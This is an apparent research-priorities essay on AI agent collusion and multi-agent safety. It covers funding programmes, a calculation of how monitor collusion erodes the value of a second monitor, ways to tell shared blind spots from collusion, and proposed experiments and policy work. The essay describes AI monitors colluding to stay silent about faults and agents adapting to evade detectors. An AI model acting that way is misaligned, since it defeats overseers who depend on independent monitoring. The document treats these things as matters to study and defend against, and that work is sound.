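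One can apply the same idea to research by asking who would use the result. A better way to measure collusion mainly helps overseers, while a recipe for robust cooperation between language models helps any agents that want to cooperate, including monitors. Even a detector carries some risk, since Hammond and colleagues cite work in which a market manipulator adapted to evade successively better detectors, although its manipulation became less effective. The dual-use objection is therefore a good reason to prefer measurement and defence, and to be cautious about releasing ready-made cooperative programs. But agents have already colluded without help from this literature, so the objection doesn't justify leaving the subject alone.

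### Who funds the work

UK AISI leads the Alignment Project, an international fund for alignment research in general. Its first round awarded over £27 million to more than 60 projects, in grants of £50,000 to £1 million, according to the programme's website, *The Alignment Project*. One of these projects, "Formal Verification of Collusion in Transparent AI Agents", supported the work of Duclaux and colleagues. UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* describes another, in which the economists Dirk Bergemann, Stephen Morris and colleagues study rules and incentives for AI systems. Part of their project is about designing what an AI system remembers and forgets, which could matter for collusion that relies on punishing past behaviour.

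The Alignment Project is closed to applications and unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026, though UK AISI expects to offer other academic grants.

The largest call devoted to interacting agents is newer. In June 2026, Cooperative AI Foundation's *\$10m Funding Call Launched with Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind, and ARIA* (2026) offered grants of up to \$300,000 or \$1 million for work on large populations of agents with different owners. (ARIA is a British government research funder.) The call has four priorities:

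- realistic environments for testing agents, such as virtual marketplaces
- how networks of agents acquire new abilities or become unstable
- stress tests of protocols for identity, reputation and commitment
- ways to monitor and control agents after deployment

Applications closed on 9 August, and the foundation expected to name the recipients in autumn.

Schmidt Sciences' agenda covers collusion and commitment devices but excludes policy and governance. In its *Request for Proposals* on multi-agent security, Foresight Institute asks for safeguards against collusion and prefers practical implementations to purely theoretical work. A theorist not planning experiments would therefore have had a better chance with UK AISI, which lists the open problems of Critch and colleagues among the questions it wants answered.

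### Is the field still neglected?

Multi-agent safety as a whole is much less neglected than it was. According to Cooperative AI Foundation's *Announcements*, the foundation's first major grant was \$500,000, for a laboratory at Carnegie Mellon University that another funder supported with \$3 million. The 2026 call alone offers up to twenty times as much as that first grant. For comparison, Open Philanthropy, the largest philanthropic funder in the area, spent about \$12 million on technical alignment and oversight projects in 2024, according to Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*. Interest among young researchers has grown too. Cooperative AI Foundation's *Announcing the 2026 Cooperative AI PhD Fellows* (2026) reports 240 applications for 14 places, up 35 percent in a year. At least two of the new fellows will work on covert coordination or collusion.

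The theory still has very few researchers. Shallow Review's *Theory for aligning multiple AIs* estimates that the whole area has about ten full-time researchers, and program games are only part of that area. The Singapore report's priorities for AI agents in the economy include sandboxes, monitoring and ways to identify agents, but not commitment devices.

A field with few researchers won't necessarily gain much from another one. AI agents have made clearly stated theorems easier to prove, as the Lean proofs for Duclaux and colleagues show. This makes the work more tractable, but it also raises $q$, the chance that somebody will get the same result soon without the grant. So far, AI helps less with deciding which definitions capture a real danger and which assumptions a deployed system meets. That work is therefore less likely to be done soon without a grant than the proof of a conjecture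 from a published list.

Policy research may be the most neglected part, since Schmidt Sciences excludes it and the foundation's 2026 call is for technical work. The people who make the case for this field also often have a stake in it. Lewis Hammond, the taxonomy's lead author, is research director of the foundation that published it and launched the call. Agreement between the field's main report and its main funder is therefore not independent evidence, though the arguments may still be right.

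### Findings that should change the priority

The value of a second monitor gives one fairly precise test. Suppose one monitor catches 80 percent of faults. Two monitors that work independently catch 96 percent, because both miss a fault only 4 percent of the time. If the pair instead colludes with probability $s$ and then reports nothing, it catches a share of

$$0.96\,(1-s).$$

This is better than a single monitor only if $s$ is below 1/6. If the monitors collude a quarter of the time, the two together catch 72 percent, and the overseer would do better to switch one off. An experiment that found collusion rates this high in realistic conditions would justify a large increase in funding. A rate of 1 percent would suggest that other safety problems matter more, at least for the models tested.

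Shared blind spots can look like collusion. If two copies of a monitor each catch 80 percent of faults and miss exactly the same ones, they catch only 80 percent together, even if both are honest. To distinguish shared blind spots from collusion, experimenters can plant faults that each copy reliably reports when working alone, then check whether the pair still reports them.

Other findings would favour some kinds of work over others:

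| Finding | How priorities should change |
|---|---|
| **Current language models start to collude at some level of transparency, as the toy programs did** | Raise work on what monitors may learn about each other |
| **Isolation and a safe way to abandon a task stop unwanted coordination at several laboratories** | Lower work on collusion within one company, but not between companies |
| **A widely used protocol adds code disclosure or binding commitments** | Raise work on that protocol, ahead of general theory |
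| **Simple contracts support cooperation as well as code-reading does** | Lower work on code-reading for useful cooperation |
| **Agents make binding threats in realistic negotiations** | Raise work on limits to commitment |
| **AI systems solve the remaining formal problems cheaply** | Lower grants for proving known conjectures |

On present evidence, experiments on monitors and protocols deserve more funding than further matches between toy programs. Agents have colluded outside the laboratory, so the danger is no longer speculative, but there is still little evidence that reading each other's code in particular will cause them to collude. A modest amount of theory is also worth funding because it costs little and can help experimenters decide what to measure.

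### Choosing a project

A theorist could start with UK AISI's question of what it means for two AI models to be independent when a safety method relies on their independence. Uncorrelated errors aren't enough, because two monitors could make unrelated errors in every test and still agree to stay silent once they can recognise each other. A useful definition would have to cover what information the models have about each other and what they gain from silence, and an overseer would need some way to check that the models meet it.

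UK AISI also asks which notion of equilibrium to use for AI agents. A standard one, subgame perfect equilibrium, rules out threats that an agent would not want to carry out if its demand were refused. It therefore predicts that nobody would hand over a coin to avoid nuclear annihilation, but it fails once the threatening agent can commit in advance to carrying out the threat. A smaller project would be to find conditions under which more transparency always makes cooperation easier to sustain, a question that Duclaux and colleagues leave open.

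An experimenter could run the test with planted faults on several current models and vary what each monitor learns about its partner: nothing, the name of its base model, its prompt, or its record of past reports. This would show whether deployed models have a threshold like the one in the toy programs. In *Collusion*, a description of its funding priorities, the Cooperative AI Foundation asks for detection methods that also catch hidden messages, so someone with a background in interpretability could look for collusion inside the models. Either experiment should include a task where coordination is useful, to count how often the detector or the restriction would also stop coordination like that of the hospitals' agents.

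Developers need to test their agents against each other but don't want to reveal commercial secrets. Hammond and colleagues suggest that government safety institutes could help. A policy researcher could draft an agreement for such tests that sets out who runs them, which results each company sees, and what happens when two agents collude although each passed its own tests. The last of these is difficult to settle because, as Idowu and colleagues point out, coordination is hard to attribute to a particular agent, and owners can easily copy or modify the agents.

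Another policy project would be to design a record of which commercial agents share a base model. Hammond and colleagues recommend similar records to guard against failures that hit many systems at once, but a regulator could also use them to decide which markets to watch for collusion. The researcher would have to decide who may read the record, because a public one would also let each agent find out when it is dealing with a copy of itself.
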